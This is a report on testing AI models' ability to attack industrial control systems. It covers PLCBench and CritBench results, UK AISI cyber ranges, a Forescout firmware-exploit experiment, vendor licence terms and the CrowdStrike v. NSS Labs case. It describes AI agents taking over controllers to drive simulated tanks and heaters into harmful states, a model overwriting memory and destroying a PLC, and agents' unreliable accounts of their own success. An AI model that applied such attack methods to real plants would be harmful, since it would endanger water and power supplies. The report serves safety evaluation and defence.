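# Cooperation of equipment vendors and plant operators in testing AI against industrial control systems

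## What a realistic test needs and who holds it

Industrial control systems are the controllers, operator screens, software and networks that run physical processes such as water treatment and power generation. They are part of operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. As AI models have become better at breaking into ordinary computers, AI developers and governments have begun to ask whether a model could also attack a power station or a waterworks. To find out, a tester needs equipment, licensed software and details of real plants. Most of these belong to vendors, which make the control equipment, and to asset owners, the utilities and companies that run the plants. Published tests of AI models made with a vendor's help are rare, so much of the evidence on such cooperation comes from older programmes that test the equipment itself.

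*Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in August that hackers were already using AI against Siemens controllers in critical US sectors. The US National Security Agency and other agencies issued a joint advisory on the attacks that month.

### One command in a small water plant

A simple example is a waterworks with one storage tank, one pump and one level sensor. An operator who wants more water in the tank by morning raises the target level on the operator screen from 60 to 70 per cent. The screen's software sends this number, the set point, over the plant network to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer wired to the pump and the sensor. In a repeating cycle measured in milliseconds, the PLC reads the sensor, runs its control program and updates its outputs. On the next cycle the level is below the new set point,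 so the program switches on the output that starts the pump. The sensor turns the rising level into an electrical signal, which the PLC reads, and at 70 per cent the program stops the pump. Throughout, the screen displays the level, and a database called the historian stores it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls this circuit a control loop in its 2023 guide to OT security. Larger plants nest these loops, so that one loop's measurement sets another's target. Dangerous processes often have a separate safety system that forces a shutdown when a reading passes a limit.

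The waterworks owns the pump, the sensor, the PLC, the screen and the readings in the historian. It usually has only a licence for the firmware, the vendor's built-in software that links the PLC's hardware to the programs running on it. It also usually has only a licence for the vendor's engineering software, which engineers use to write the control program and load it into the PLC. Ownership of the control program is less clear, because its author is often a system integrator, a contractor that assembles products from several vendors into a working plant. In *Has anyone encountered PROPRIETARY LADDER LOGIC?*, a thread on an engineers' forum, one contributor sums up the common view that ownership depends on whether the customer paid for the programming as work for hire or the vendor developed the code at its own expense. A forum is weak evidence on a point of law, but the thread does show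 that the plant's operator may not be free to hand over the control program.

A realistic test also needs the list that ties addresses in the PLC to plant equipment. Every input and output has an address, and engineers usually attach a readable label to it, such as "Valve 1". One make of PLC may represent the pump command as a named symbol and another as a numbered register. Without the list, a person with full access to the controller sees numbers changing and cannot easily tell the pump from an alarm. The list is part of the plant configuration, meaning the control programs, network layout, settings and process data specific to one site.

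### How an AI model connects to a plant

A capability test here measures an AI model's ability to attack industrial control systems. The evaluator is whoever designs, runs and scores the test. AI developers need such tests for their safety policies. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, reports that most of these policies set two thresholds for cyber risk. A model crosses one if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other if it can carry out a whole attack with no human involved. Crossing either threshold calls for extra safeguards. The Forum adds that developers do not yet have a settled way to estimate real risk from test scores, and asks for more work with domain experts.

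A language model on its own only produces text. An AI agent is a model plus a program that carries out the actions the model chooses. *CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model picks a tool, the program runs it and returns the output, and the model adds the output to its memory and picks again. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or runs out of time or text budget. The paper's 81 tasks concern digital substations, the switching stations of the power grid. The tests replaced all physical equipment with a program on an ordinary computer that imitated it and used real industrial protocols. A separate record of the imitated device's state showed whether, for example, a circuit breaker had actually changed position.

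*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent against four commercial PLCs, from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi. Each ran a control program for a simulated process, such as a tank or a heater. The agent worked in an isolated computing environment with general programming tools and public software for communicating with PLCs. A simulator sent sensor values to the PLC, read its commands and calculated how the water level or temperature would change. Engineers call this a hardware-in-the-loop test, and it allows them to use a real controller without putting a physical plant at risk.

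The agent received the PLC's network address, a description of the process, a harmful goal and limited readings, but not the control program or the list of addresses. It had 100 actions and an hour, and it succeeded only if the simulated process stayed in the harmful state for 30 seconds. Scoring used recordings of network traffic and of the process, which the agent could not alter, because an agent's account of its success is unreliable. Across five models, 75 of 240 runs succeeded.

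### The inventory

PLCBench shows how much a university group can do with its own equipment. Testing a particular plant requires more, and the additional items have to be obtained in different ways.

| Item | Who holds it | How an evaluator can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers | Vendor; asset owner for installed units | New or second-hand; a software controller can imitate one |
| Firmware | Vendor | With the controller, new or used; source code only from the vendor |
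| Engineering software and licence keys | Vendor; whoever locked a given program | New, under licence; keys to a locked program only from their holder |
| Manuals | Vendor | Mostly public; internal service documents only from the vendor |
| Control programs | Asset owner, integrator or vendor, depending on the contract | Imitated by writing new ones; the real ones only from their holder |
| Network drawings | Asset owner, integrator | Imitated; the real ones only from their holder |
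| Process data | Asset owner | Imitated with a simulator; real records only from the asset owner |
| Staff who know the plant | Asset owner, integrator | Consultants for general knowledge; for one site, only its own people and contractors |

Controllers are the easiest part of a realistic test to obtain. Zhou and colleagues owned all four that they used. Controllers can also be bought used. ICSCSI, a website on control-system security, lists the contents of a laboratory that grew over 16 years, apparently in order to sell it. The laboratory's controllers are set up to be interchangeable, and all those that share a common protocol run the same program. This is useful for teaching but quite unlike a plant, where each controller has its own job. Software controllers, which do the work of a PLC on an ordinary computer, are even cheaper, and one of them, OpenPLC, is open source.

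Researchers can buy the hardware but have not tested much of it. López-Morales, Planta and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed 133 papers on PLC security and found that researchers had tried 95 of 119 attack methods on only one hardware model. Roughly none of the research covered Mitsubishi, which had 14 per cent of the world market. The review does not establish why. Researchers do have to license and learn another set of engineering software for each additional brand, and a vendor that lent its hardware and software could fill such a gap fairly cheaply.

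Licence keys can block a test even after the plant has agreed to it. Rockwell Automation's *License Source Protection for Routines and Add-On Instructions* explains that users without the right licence cannot open a project that contains protected parts. Its *License-based Source and Execution Protection* describes a further lock that lets protected code run only on an approved controller. The licence can be stored on a USB key. ABB's *General information about write and access protection* similarly recommends encrypting project files with a key or certificate rather than a password, because authorised users then have no password to share. So a waterworks could give an evaluator its complete project file, and the evaluator might still be unable to read it or run it on a spare PLC until the integrator or machine builder that locked it also agreed.

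The plant configuration is the hardest part of a realistic test to buy. In a 2017 paper, *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*, Green, Krotofil and Abbasi coined the term "process comprehension" for an understanding of everything that keeps a service such as water treatment running safely. Using a small testbed, they showed that the information behind this understanding is spread across control programs, screen configurations, historians and engineering diagrams, and that no single device holds all of it. An engineer's original control program includes titles and comments, but a copy taken from the controller may lack them and be very hard to interpret. They wrote that public sources seldom contain this knowledge and that people tend to gain it by working in real plants.

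López-Morales and colleagues found that 97 of the 119 attack methods required no knowledge of the plant around the controller. This conflicts less than it seems to with the finding of Green and colleagues, who considered the harder aim of steering a process to a chosen bad state without the operators noticing. Crashing a controller or overwriting its program takes knowledge of the product. Purchased equipment is therefore enough to test whether a model can stop a PLC, but not to test credibly whether it can spoil a particular town's water without being noticed.

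The evaluator also needs more information than the agent gets. Zhou and colleagues hid the address list from the agent, but they needed it themselves to connect the simulator and score the runs. An asset owner might agree to share drawings and programs on similar terms, with a few named people but never with the model. The effect of either kind of realism on the score can be measured separately.

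### The parties and their stakes

A vendor that lends equipment learns how its products stand up to AI agents before its customers are attacked. It also risks bad publicity and takes on support costs for a test that may not lead to any sales. The system integrator is easy to overlook and has conflicting incentives. It may hold the keys to the control system and the best documentation, and it could earn fees for building the test plant, but the test could expose its own programming errors.

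Asset owners stand to gain the most safety from testing, since any harm would fall on their plants and customers. They also have to share the most sensitive material, because a file that makes a test realistic would also help a real attacker. NIST advises a plant's security team to consult the control system vendor, the system integrator or both, so many owners already have a working relationship that a test could build on.

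A realistic test gives the AI developer, the company that trains the model, firmer grounds for deciding which safeguards a release needs. A worrying result may delay the release. If the test is poor, a reassuring result may mislead the developer and everyone downstream. An outside evaluator gains data that few others have, but its credibility depends on independence, which is hard to keep when a partner can take back the equipment.

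OT security companies sit between these groups. They sell monitoring and advice to asset owners, know many plants, and have a commercial interest in the threat looking serious. Nozomi Networks, one such company, says it contributes more than a decade of OT security experience to a defence programme run by the AI developer Anthropic. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic had signed up eleven companies to help defend power and water, including a security firm, an industrial group and the consultancy PwC. Government laboratories can bring their own test plants, as Pacific Northwest National Laboratory did with a model water plant in Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*. These laboratories gain early knowledge of a national risk, but would lose vendors' trust if confidential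 material leaked.

### Testing a product and testing a model

An owner who agrees to lend a controller could be agreeing to either product testing or model testing. In product testing, which most existing programmes do, people look for flaws in the equipment and the vendor repairs them. In model testing, people use the equipment to evaluate the AI model.

PLCBench is a clear case of model testing. Zhou and colleagues claim no new flaw in any vendor's product. Their agents used documented functions of controllers that the researchers had deliberately left open to changes. Where protection fell short, the fault was in the researchers' own control programs. In the heating process, the harmful range began at 130°C, but the protective trip acted only above 135°C. The results therefore give vendors little to repair. An asset owner would want to know whether its own program has such a gap, and it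 cannot learn that from a benchmark that uses programs the researchers wrote.

The two projects also differ in what they need after a flaw is found. A vendor wants to fix it quickly and then has no further use for the flawed version. An evaluator wants the target to stay unchanged, perhaps for years, so that later models face the same test and their scores are comparable. Equipment lent only until the flaw is fixed is therefore of limited use to an evaluator.

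If skilled people search a controller and find no flaw, that is mildly good news for the vendor, but if an AI agent fails to disturb a process, the model may be weak, the target may be broken, or the goal may be impossible. Zhou and colleagues checked for the last two possibilities before any agent started. They ran each process untouched for an hour to check that it stayed stable, then ran a hidden script, written with full knowledge of the addresses, to prove that the harmful state could be reached. They could write the script because they had built the process themselves. The same check on a real waterworks requires someone who knows how that plant can fail, and that person most likely works for the asset owner.

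## How much real equipment and plant detail change the result

An evaluator needs help from vendors and asset owners only if their equipment and knowledge would change the score. If an AI agent did equally well against a cheap imitation and a real plant, the evaluator could use the imitation. Few experiments test this directly, and PLCBench comes closest. Zhou and colleagues ran the same five models against real controllers and a software controller, then repeated some runs with more information about the process.

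### Real controllers and a software controller

Zhou and colleagues paired each of their four PLCs with the same four simulated processes. In the easiest, the agent had to keep a single tank more than 85 per cent full. In the hardest, two pumps fed four connected tanks, and the agent had to overfill one tank while holding another between 45 and 60 per cent. The other two processes involved heating. Five models tried each pairing three times, for a total of 240 runs. Each model also tried each process three times on the software controller, for another 60 runs.

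To cause harm, an agent has to change a controller value that the process depends on, such as a set point or a pump command. It then has to choose changes that hold the process in the harmful state for 30 seconds while the control program works against them. The table shows these steps separately.

| | Four real PLCs | Software controller |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 240 | 60 |
| Agent changed a relevant value | 137 (57.1%) | 60 (100%) |
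| Agent held the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 (31.3%) | 30 (50.0%) |
| Success rate once a relevant value had changed | 54.7% | 50.0% |

The overall success rate is the share of runs in which the agents changed a relevant value, multiplied by the share of those runs that succeeded. On the real PLCs, this is 57.1 per cent times 54.7 per cent, or 31.3 per cent. On the software controller, it is 100 per cent times 50 per cent, or 50 per cent. If the agents had changed a relevant value in every run on the real PLCs and then succeeded at the same rate as before, they would have succeeded in about 55 per cent of runs, slightly more than on the software controller. The whole gap of 19 percentage points therefore arises in the first step, reaching the controller.

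Even the small advantage of real hardware in the later step is probably due to which models reached it. GPT 5.5, by far the strongest of the five, accounts for 40 of the 137 runs that changed a relevant value on the real PLCs, but only 12 of the 60 on the software controller. It turned 38 of its 40 into sustained harm, while the other four models did so in 37 of 97. Giving GPT 5.5 the same one-fifth weight as on the software controller lowers the later step's success rate on real PLCs to 49.5 per cent, practically the same as the software controller's 50.

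Reaching the real controllers was harder because each used a different protocol. The agent had to work out which one it was facing, choose a public software library for it and get the settings right. The software controller used one widely supported protocol, Modbus, for everything. Nearly all the losses came from two of the four PLCs, and agents reached the other two in almost every run, so real hardware was not an obstacle in itself. Zhou and colleagues caution that each protocol appeared on only one PLC, so they cannot separate the protocol's effect from that of the device's other features.

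Most of the five models cannot reliably take control of a controller even when they can reach it over the network, but an evaluator with only the software controller would have concluded that all five can. Evaluators can avoid this error without a vendor's active help by buying more brands of controller and the engineering software to load programs onto them.

The choice of model mattered much more than the choice of hardware. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs on real PLCs. Gemini 3.5 Flash came second with 15 successes, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had five. An evaluator with a limited budget would probably learn more by testing the newest model on imperfect equipment than by testing last year's model on excellent equipment.

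### What process information adds

In a further experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave the agents extra readings from the process, covering intermediate physical quantities, the state of the control loop and short summaries of recent values. They kept the list of addresses and the control program hidden. They used the two PLCs that the agents could already read reliably and left out the single tank, so that difficulty in reaching the controller would not affect the result.

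Each condition had 90 runs, matched by controller, process, model and repetition. With the ordinary view, the agents changed a relevant value in 86 runs and went on to cause sustained harm in 38 of those (44 per cent). With the better view, they changed a relevant value in 89 runs and caused sustained harm in 57 of those (64 per cent). Chance is unlikely to explain the 19 additional cases of harm, but the exact size of the effect is less certain because the runs reused the same few models and processes.

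Better information raised the success rate by about as much as the software controller did, but at a different stage of the attack. It helped the agent steer the process once it had access, but didn't help it gain access. This fits what Green and colleagues argue, that an attacker has to understand the process to carry out a targeted attack rather than just cause a crash.

Zhou and colleagues wrote a hidden script from the full address list, and its results give a rough idea of how much additional knowledge could help. The script reached the harmful state in all 16 pairings of controller and process, taking between 50 and 345 seconds. The agents had an hour and succeeded in fewer than a third of their runs. Part of that difference comes from the skill of the people who wrote the script, but much of it must come from knowing the addresses.

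How much information an agent should get depends on the attacker the evaluator has in mind. Someone who has already broken into an operator's workstation can see most of the readings that changed the result here, so a test that withholds them will understate the danger from such an attacker. Zhou and colleagues could easily supply useful readings because they had written the equations for the process. For a real waterworks, the owner would have to supply them.

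### What PLCBench leaves out

In every run, the agent started on a network from which it could reach the PLC. The test setup had one controller and simulated the plant with a few equations. The protective logic ran inside the same PLC, with no separate safety system behind it. Zhou and colleagues did not study damage to equipment, effects across a whole plant or the response of operators, who in a real plant might notice the tank level rising and shut a valve by hand.

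Some of the rules probably helped the agents and others held them back, and it is hard to say which effect was larger. The instructions told the agents that the goal was achievable, which a real attacker could not honestly promise, and that they should not give up. Other rules barred them from stopping or reprogramming the controller and limited them to ten operations per second.

The 31 per cent success rate also depends heavily on gaps in the researchers' own control programs. In the single-tank process, the harmful range began at 85 per cent, but the protective logic activated only at 90. Of the 34 runs that changed a relevant value in that process, 25 succeeded. If the protection had activated at 85, the task would have been much harder or impossible for the same agents. Engineers choose this threshold in a real plant, and Zhou and colleagues had no real plant's setting to copy. The 31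 per cent is therefore a good basis for comparing models and controllers under fixed conditions, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often an agent would succeed against a working waterworks.

Zhou and colleagues write that they do not rely on vendor coordination as a safeguard. A vendor may still have known of the work, but their test shows that a university group can run such a test without making a vendor's cooperation part of the design.

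### Tests without real controllers

CritBench, the benchmark on digital substations, goes further in replacing equipment with software. Of its 81 tasks, 30 concern configuration files, 30 recordings of network traffic, and 21 require the agent to interact with a live, emulated device. The configuration files came from real hardware, and the best model, GPT-5.1, had little trouble with them. On the emulated devices, it scored 60 per cent with general computing tools and 98 per cent when Keppler and colleagues added tools they had built for substation protocols. The other four models gained between 17 and 57 percentage points on the same tasks, so tools that a research group can write itself had a large effect.

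A success in CritBench is weaker evidence of physical harm than a success in PLCBench. The task ended once an agent opened an emulated circuit breaker, and no simulated grid reacted. In PLCBench, that would count only as changing a relevant value, and 62 of the 137 runs that got that far on real PLCs still failed to hold the harmful state. Keppler and colleagues acknowledge that emulation cannot replace research on vendors' own firmware and on the protective relays in the field, which cut the power when they detect a fault. They plan to move some tasks onto real hardware.

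Frenos, a security company, tested models without a real or simulated target. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reported in October that the company had given ten models information about possible industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps of an attack. Three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90 per cent of attempts, while three others that Frenos also considered frontier models did so in only 18 to 32 per cent. Frenos did not name the models, so nobody else can check the ranking, and it sells security to the industry that the results would alarm. High planning scores are a reason to run a test on equipment, but they cannot replace one because they do not show whether a controller would reject the attack or a control loop would undo its effects.

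The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has a simulated industrial network for attack and defence exercises, called Cooling Tower. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* says this does not show that the model is weak at attacking operational technology (OT), because it got stuck in the parts of the network that imitate ordinary office computing. GPT-5.5 failed in the same way, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

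Realistic control equipment is worth having only when a model can reach it. Neither model got past the office network, so even the most faithful copy of a power station behind it would not have changed the score, and AISI would have learned nothing from borrowing a vendor's real controllers in April.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview, from a later stage of its training, completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. No model had done so before. AISI describes its ranges as small and undefended, and the attacker starts with a foothold in the network. AISI had also noted in the April evaluation that there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The May result therefore shows that a model can carry an attack from an office network through to a simulated control system when nobody is trying to stop it.

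AISI's latest result concerns a different range, Zero Energy, which was the hardest the Institute had built. Two OpenAI models beat it in December, and *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) names them as GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy as a hardened, simulated enterprise network with no route planted for the attacker. It is not a power plant, despite its name, so the result is not direct evidence about industrial equipment. But if models can now get through a hardened office network, more of the remaining uncertainty lies in the control system behind it, which is the part that test ranges imitate least well.

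### An exploit for a real controller

PLCBench agents used functions that the controllers offered openly. Real hardware is much harder to replace when the attack involves breaking into the controller's own firmware. In September 2026 Forescout, a security company, published an experiment on two similar PLCs made by WAGO. Its researchers already had a working exploit for one of the PLCs, a program that uses a flaw to take control of the device, and they tested whether an AI model could adapt it to the other. They started with the old exploit, a copy of the second PLC's firmware and one physical unit. They didn't have the source code or a debugger, which shows what a program is doing inside the device while it runs.

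The researchers began with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and moved to Claude Opus 4.6 after several sessions had failed. The final stage took one session of 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model usage. That figure excludes the earlier sessions and the considerable time the researcher spent. The researcher steered the model away from dead ends, supplied analysis of the firmware and pointed it to the location of the flaw. Daniel dos Santos, Forescout's head of research, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI had not built the exploit entirely on its own.

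Once the model and the researcher had found out why the early versions failed, the model produced two working, harmless demonstrations in 12 minutes. The researchers then asked for something more ambitious, and one of the model's attempts overwrote permanent memory and destroyed the PLC. Forescout was accountable only to itself for the loss, whereas an evaluator with a borrowed device would have had to settle with the lender. Forescout acknowledges that the same researcher might have done the job faster, more cheaply and without destroying the PLC if they had not used AI.

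This is one exploit on one device, and newer models have since overtaken the ones used. It cannot give a success rate, and because a skilled person helped throughout, it does not measure what the models can do alone. It does show that such a test uses up hardware. A software imitation would not have broken in the same way, and it might not have contained the same flaw. Repeating the experiment often enough to produce a success rate would require a stock of spare PLCs.

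Forescout thinks a debugger would have made failed attempts in the experiment easier to diagnose. A vendor could give the evaluator a debugger or the source code without giving either to the agent. The evaluator could then distinguish attempts that nearly worked from hopeless ones, while the agent faced the same closed device as a real attacker. If the agent also had the debugger, the test would measure what an unusually well-equipped insider could do.

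### The case for managing without cooperation

On this evidence, an evaluator with money can do much of this testing without help from vendors or plant operators. It can buy several brands of controller. Testing on these lowered the scores by exposing weaknesses in the agents that had not shown up on the software controller. The evaluator can also build special tools and test newer models, both of which raised the scores. Longer runs would probably raise them too. In PLCBench, GPT 5.5 had 28 successes after 50 actions and 38 when the runs ended at 100. AISI also found that scores on its corporate range were still rising at the largest budget it tried.

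Private laboratories can also run such tests on physical equipment. In October, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reported on tests by the US consultancy Booz Allen in its own isolated OT laboratory. The models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment. Starting from a break-in at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen sells cyber security services, and the perfect score may partly reflect how hard its own staff chose to make the scenarios.

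Tests on purchased controllers and a reasonable simulation may be enough for an AI developer to make some decisions. If a model repeatedly carries out whole attacks on its own in such tests, the developer has good reason to add safeguards without waiting for a utility's drawings. Agreements with vendors and asset owners also take time, and results can change in the meantime, as AISI's result on Cooling Tower did between April and May.

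The argument is much weaker when a model fails. Because Zhou and colleagues had built every process themselves, they could rule out a broken target or an impossible goal, but not the possibility that a real plant would be easier to attack. A real plant might have a wider gap between normal operation and its protective limits, or an old controller with a fault that the vendor knows about and the evaluator does not. A developer that wants to say a model is safe to release needs to know that its test plant is at least as easy to attack as the real ones, and it cannot buy that knowledge directly.

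The simulated processes may also be getting too easy. GPT 5.5 caused sustained harm in 95 per cent of the runs in which it changed a relevant value, which leaves little room to measure further progress on that part of PLCBench. Researchers can invent harder processes, with more tanks and stricter conditions, but they would be guessing which difficulties matter. Real plants have operators, separate safety systems and years of undocumented adjustments, and an asset owner could say which of these would stop an attack.

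Owners can rarely offer the live plant. Sabin notes that industrial systems can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack might interrupt a service. An owner can realistically provide a copy of the plant's control program, past readings to check the simulation against, and an engineer who can say whether the simulated accident could happen at the plant. None of the experiments above ran the same agents on both an invented process and a faithful copy of a working one. That comparison would directly measure the value of an owner's help, but it requires an owner who agrees to take part.

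## Software licences, copyright and terms of use

An evaluator that buys a controller must still follow the vendor's licence for the firmware and engineering software. Rockwell Automation, a large US vendor, revised its standard contract, the *Software and Cloud Services Agreement* (2026), in April. It defines software to include firmware and manuals, and a customer accepts the whole contract by downloading, installing or using any of them. A university can therefore breach the contract by testing a PLC it has bought.

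### What the buyer agrees to

Rockwell's terms forbid customers to reverse engineer its software (take a finished program apart to learn how it works) unless the law gives them that right. Customers also may not bypass a password or any other protection. These terms would hinder an experiment like Forescout's on the WAGO firmware, but they matter much less to a test like PLCBench, whose agents used open functions.

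Two other terms could affect even that kind of test. Customers may not use any tool or interface for a purpose that Rockwell has not authorised, which, read literally, covers almost anything unusual. They also need Rockwell's written approval before they connect other companies' software to the automation interface, which lets one program operate another. An AI agent is another company's software. An evaluator who wants to test what an agent could do after taking over an engineer's workstation therefore needs Rockwell's approval before the agent reprograms the PLC through that interface, even though a real intruder would not seek approval.

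Rockwell also forbids using its software "for benchmarking or other competitive purposes". The word "other" suggests that the drafters meant rival vendors, and an evaluator that ranks AI models does not compete with Rockwell. But results like PLCBench's also show which controllers were harder to take over, and a vendor could read that as a comparison of products. The contract is unclear on this point, so a cautious institute would probably ask Rockwell first.

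Rockwell's contract has no separate clause forbidding customers to publish test results, but it classes the software, its keys and the know-how embodied in it as confidential and forbids customers to disclose them. Publishing a success rate discloses none of these, but publishing a full account of why an attack worked might, and other researchers would need that account to check the result.

Siemens bans reverse engineering of the products it supplies as well as the software, except where mandatory law overrides the ban, and makes the customer responsible for stopping third parties from doing it. Unless Siemens agrees otherwise in writing, only the customer's own staff may use the accompanying documents, and only for operation and routine maintenance, which does not include attacking a PLC on a test bench.

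Rockwell's customers may not lend the software or make it available to anyone else, except consultants and subcontractors who use it solely to support the customer's own business. So a waterworks could hire an evaluator to test its plant with the software, but could not lend the software to an institute that is testing a model for an AI developer. Rockwell can also tie a licence to one site or one computer.

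Similar terms appear elsewhere in the industry. Brightly Software's *Software Cloud Service Supplement* (2024) requires Siemens' written consent before a customer lends the software or uses it to benefit a third party. Brightly, a Siemens company, sells maintenance-management software, so the supplement does not govern controllers. The *Software License Agreement* of ODVA, a standards body for industrial networks, prohibits licensees from using the software to provide testing services to others, which would exclude a contractor that tests for a fee.

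Rockwell's terms also make cheap second-hand equipment less useful for testing. Customers may download software and firmware only for products that they acquired from an authorised source. An evaluator that buys a used PLC from an unauthorised online seller is therefore not allowed to update its firmware. The installed version may be enough to study an old flaw, but not to test the current version against an AI agent.

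Vendors can enforce these terms with activation keys. Rockwell issues an alphanumeric code that the customer needs to activate the software. Under Siemens' *General License Conditions*, the company supplies a key where its software requires one, but the customer has to order any required dongle, a small device that plugs into the computer, separately unless the package includes it. Siemens records the type of rights a customer has bought in a certificate of licence, and its conditions for a specific product override its general ones. The terms also change. Siemens' *Vorige en oude versies*, a list of superseded contracts, shows that version 1.2 of its Universal Customer Agreement ended in April 2026 after 18 months. An evaluator that buys licences in different years may therefore hold them on different terms.

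If a customer breaches Rockwell's contract and does not fix the breach within 30 days of notice, Rockwell can end the licence, and the customer must return or destroy every copy. Losing the software may be worse than paying damages for an evaluator that needs to test later models against an unchanged target. An email from a sales engineer permitting the test would not protect the evaluator, because only a signed document from an authorised Rockwell representative can change the contract. However, the order form overrides the standard terms, so a vendor that wants to allow a test can easily write the permission there.

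### CrowdStrike and NSS Labs

The closest court case, *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc.* in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, concerns office security software. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that detects attacks on computers, and NSS Labs tested such products and published the results. According to the ruling, CrowdStrike hired NSS in April 2016 to test Falcon privately. CrowdStrike thought the results were inaccurate, and NSS did more testing. While the two were discussing a third round, NSS announced that it would also test Falcon publicly. Their contract barred NSS from using CrowdStrike's confidential information in a public test without written approval.

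NSS therefore got a copy of Falcon through Constellation, a company that had its own contract with CrowdStrike. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) describes the source as a reseller. CrowdStrike's standard terms forbade customers to give third parties access to Falcon and prohibited competitive analysis of it. On CrowdStrike's account, the terms ruled out both how NSS obtained the software and what it did with it.

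CrowdStrike sued NSS on 10 February 2017, four days before NSS was due to present its report at a large security conference, and asked for an emergency order to stop publication. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware refused on 13 February. Judge Gregory Sleet found no evidence that NSS had known the terms of Constellation's contract, since NSS said it had never had to click through them. Any breach of that contract was Constellation's and had already happened. NSS had tested Falcon from the outside, by exposing it to threats and recording what it caught, so its report revealed no trade secrets. CrowdStrike could respond to any errors in public. The judge also thought that NSS's business would be at risk if every vendor that disliked its methods could block a report.

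This reasoning protects an evaluator of industrial equipment less than the outcome suggests, because NSS benefited from never having accepted the terms, whereas an evaluator that buys from Rockwell accepts its terms by using the software. A waterworks that lent its licensed software to an evaluator without telling the vendor would, like Constellation, be the party that broke its contract.

Judge Sleet also cited the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016, which voids standard-form contract terms that stop customers from assessing a product's performance. He used it to show that the public has an interest in such assessments, and did not strike out CrowdStrike's clause. The Act protects assessments by an individual who is a party to the contract, so a company or a government institute may not be able to rely on it. It also covers only standard-form contracts, so an evaluator that negotiates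 a loan of equipment and agrees not to publish without the vendor's consent has probably given up any protection the Act offered.

NSS published its report and gave Falcon a "caution" rating. In September 2018 it sued CrowdStrike, two other security vendors and a testing-standards association, accusing them of conspiring to avoid independent tests. SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike, NSS Labs settle legal disputes over product testing* reports that NSS and CrowdStrike then settled all the lawsuits between them on confidential terms. In May 2019, as part of the settlement, NSS retracted its results and apologised. It said that its testing had been incomplete and that it had not switched on Falcon's prevention features. That December, NSS Labs (2019) announced that it had dropped the conspiracy suit but kept the right to file it again. The dispute therefore ended without a final judgment on whether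 a vendor can enforce a ban on testing.

### Why vendors keep these terms

Vendors have some good reasons for restricting tests. SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Vs NSS Labs, Round 2* quotes CrowdStrike's reasons, which were unlawful access to its software, breach of contract, piracy and improper testing. The retraction supports the last of these, because a tester who leaves a product's defences off partly measures their own setup. The same can happen with a PLC, whose protections often depend on how the installer sets it up. A vendor could fairly object to a headline about its controller if the evaluator had left it unprotected. Bans on reverse engineering also protect designs from competitors and keep some knowledge of weak points from spreading.

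NSS's retraction is not conclusive, because it came out of a confidential settlement and outsiders cannot tell how much NSS would have conceded without one. According to SearchSecurity, NSS alleged that vendors' licences left it no legal way to buy products for public tests. The standards association had also adopted a draft rule requiring testers to tell vendors in advance how they would test, which NSS compared to handing out the answers beforehand. New America's *Cybersecurity Research Shouldn't Be a Crime* describes a wider effect, in which good-faith researchers work in fear of legal threats and lawsuits.

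Advance notice to the vendor is less of a problem when the test is of an AI model. A vendor that checks its PLC's configuration beforehand does not help the model by doing so, and could save the evaluator from a mistake like the one NSS admitted. The vendor could still make the settings stricter than those its customers use, so the evaluator needs some evidence of how real plants configure the same PLC. These precautions do not require a general ban on testing or on publishing the results.

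### Breaking a software lock

A licence binds only those who accept it, but copyright law also binds a buyer who has never seen the licence. A 1998 US law prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including computer programs. The ban can apply to someone who decrypts a controller's firmware or breaks the lock an integrator put on a waterworks' control program. It should not affect a test in which an AI agent only sends commands that the PLC accepts from anyone, because the agent bypasses no access control.

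The statute has permanent exceptions. The Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021) lists among them certain security testing and some reverse engineering to make programs work together. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exemptions, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The current rule, printed in the Federal Register (2024), includes one for good-faith security research, with these conditions:

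- The researcher works on a lawfully acquired device, or on a computer system whose owner or operator has given permission.
- The sole purpose is to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw.
- The researcher works in an environment designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public.
- The researcher uses the findings primarily to make that class of device, or the people who use it, safer, and does not use them in a way that helps copyright infringement.

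Product testing fits these conditions well, but model testing is a harder case because an evaluator that decrypts a PLC's firmware so that an AI agent can attack it mainly wants to learn about the agent. The evaluator could argue that everyone who runs that PLC is safer once AI developers know what their models can do to it. A court might accept this, but a vendor could use the words "solely" and "primarily" to argue against it. The evaluator's position would be stronger if it also looked for flaws in the PLC and reported them to the vendor.

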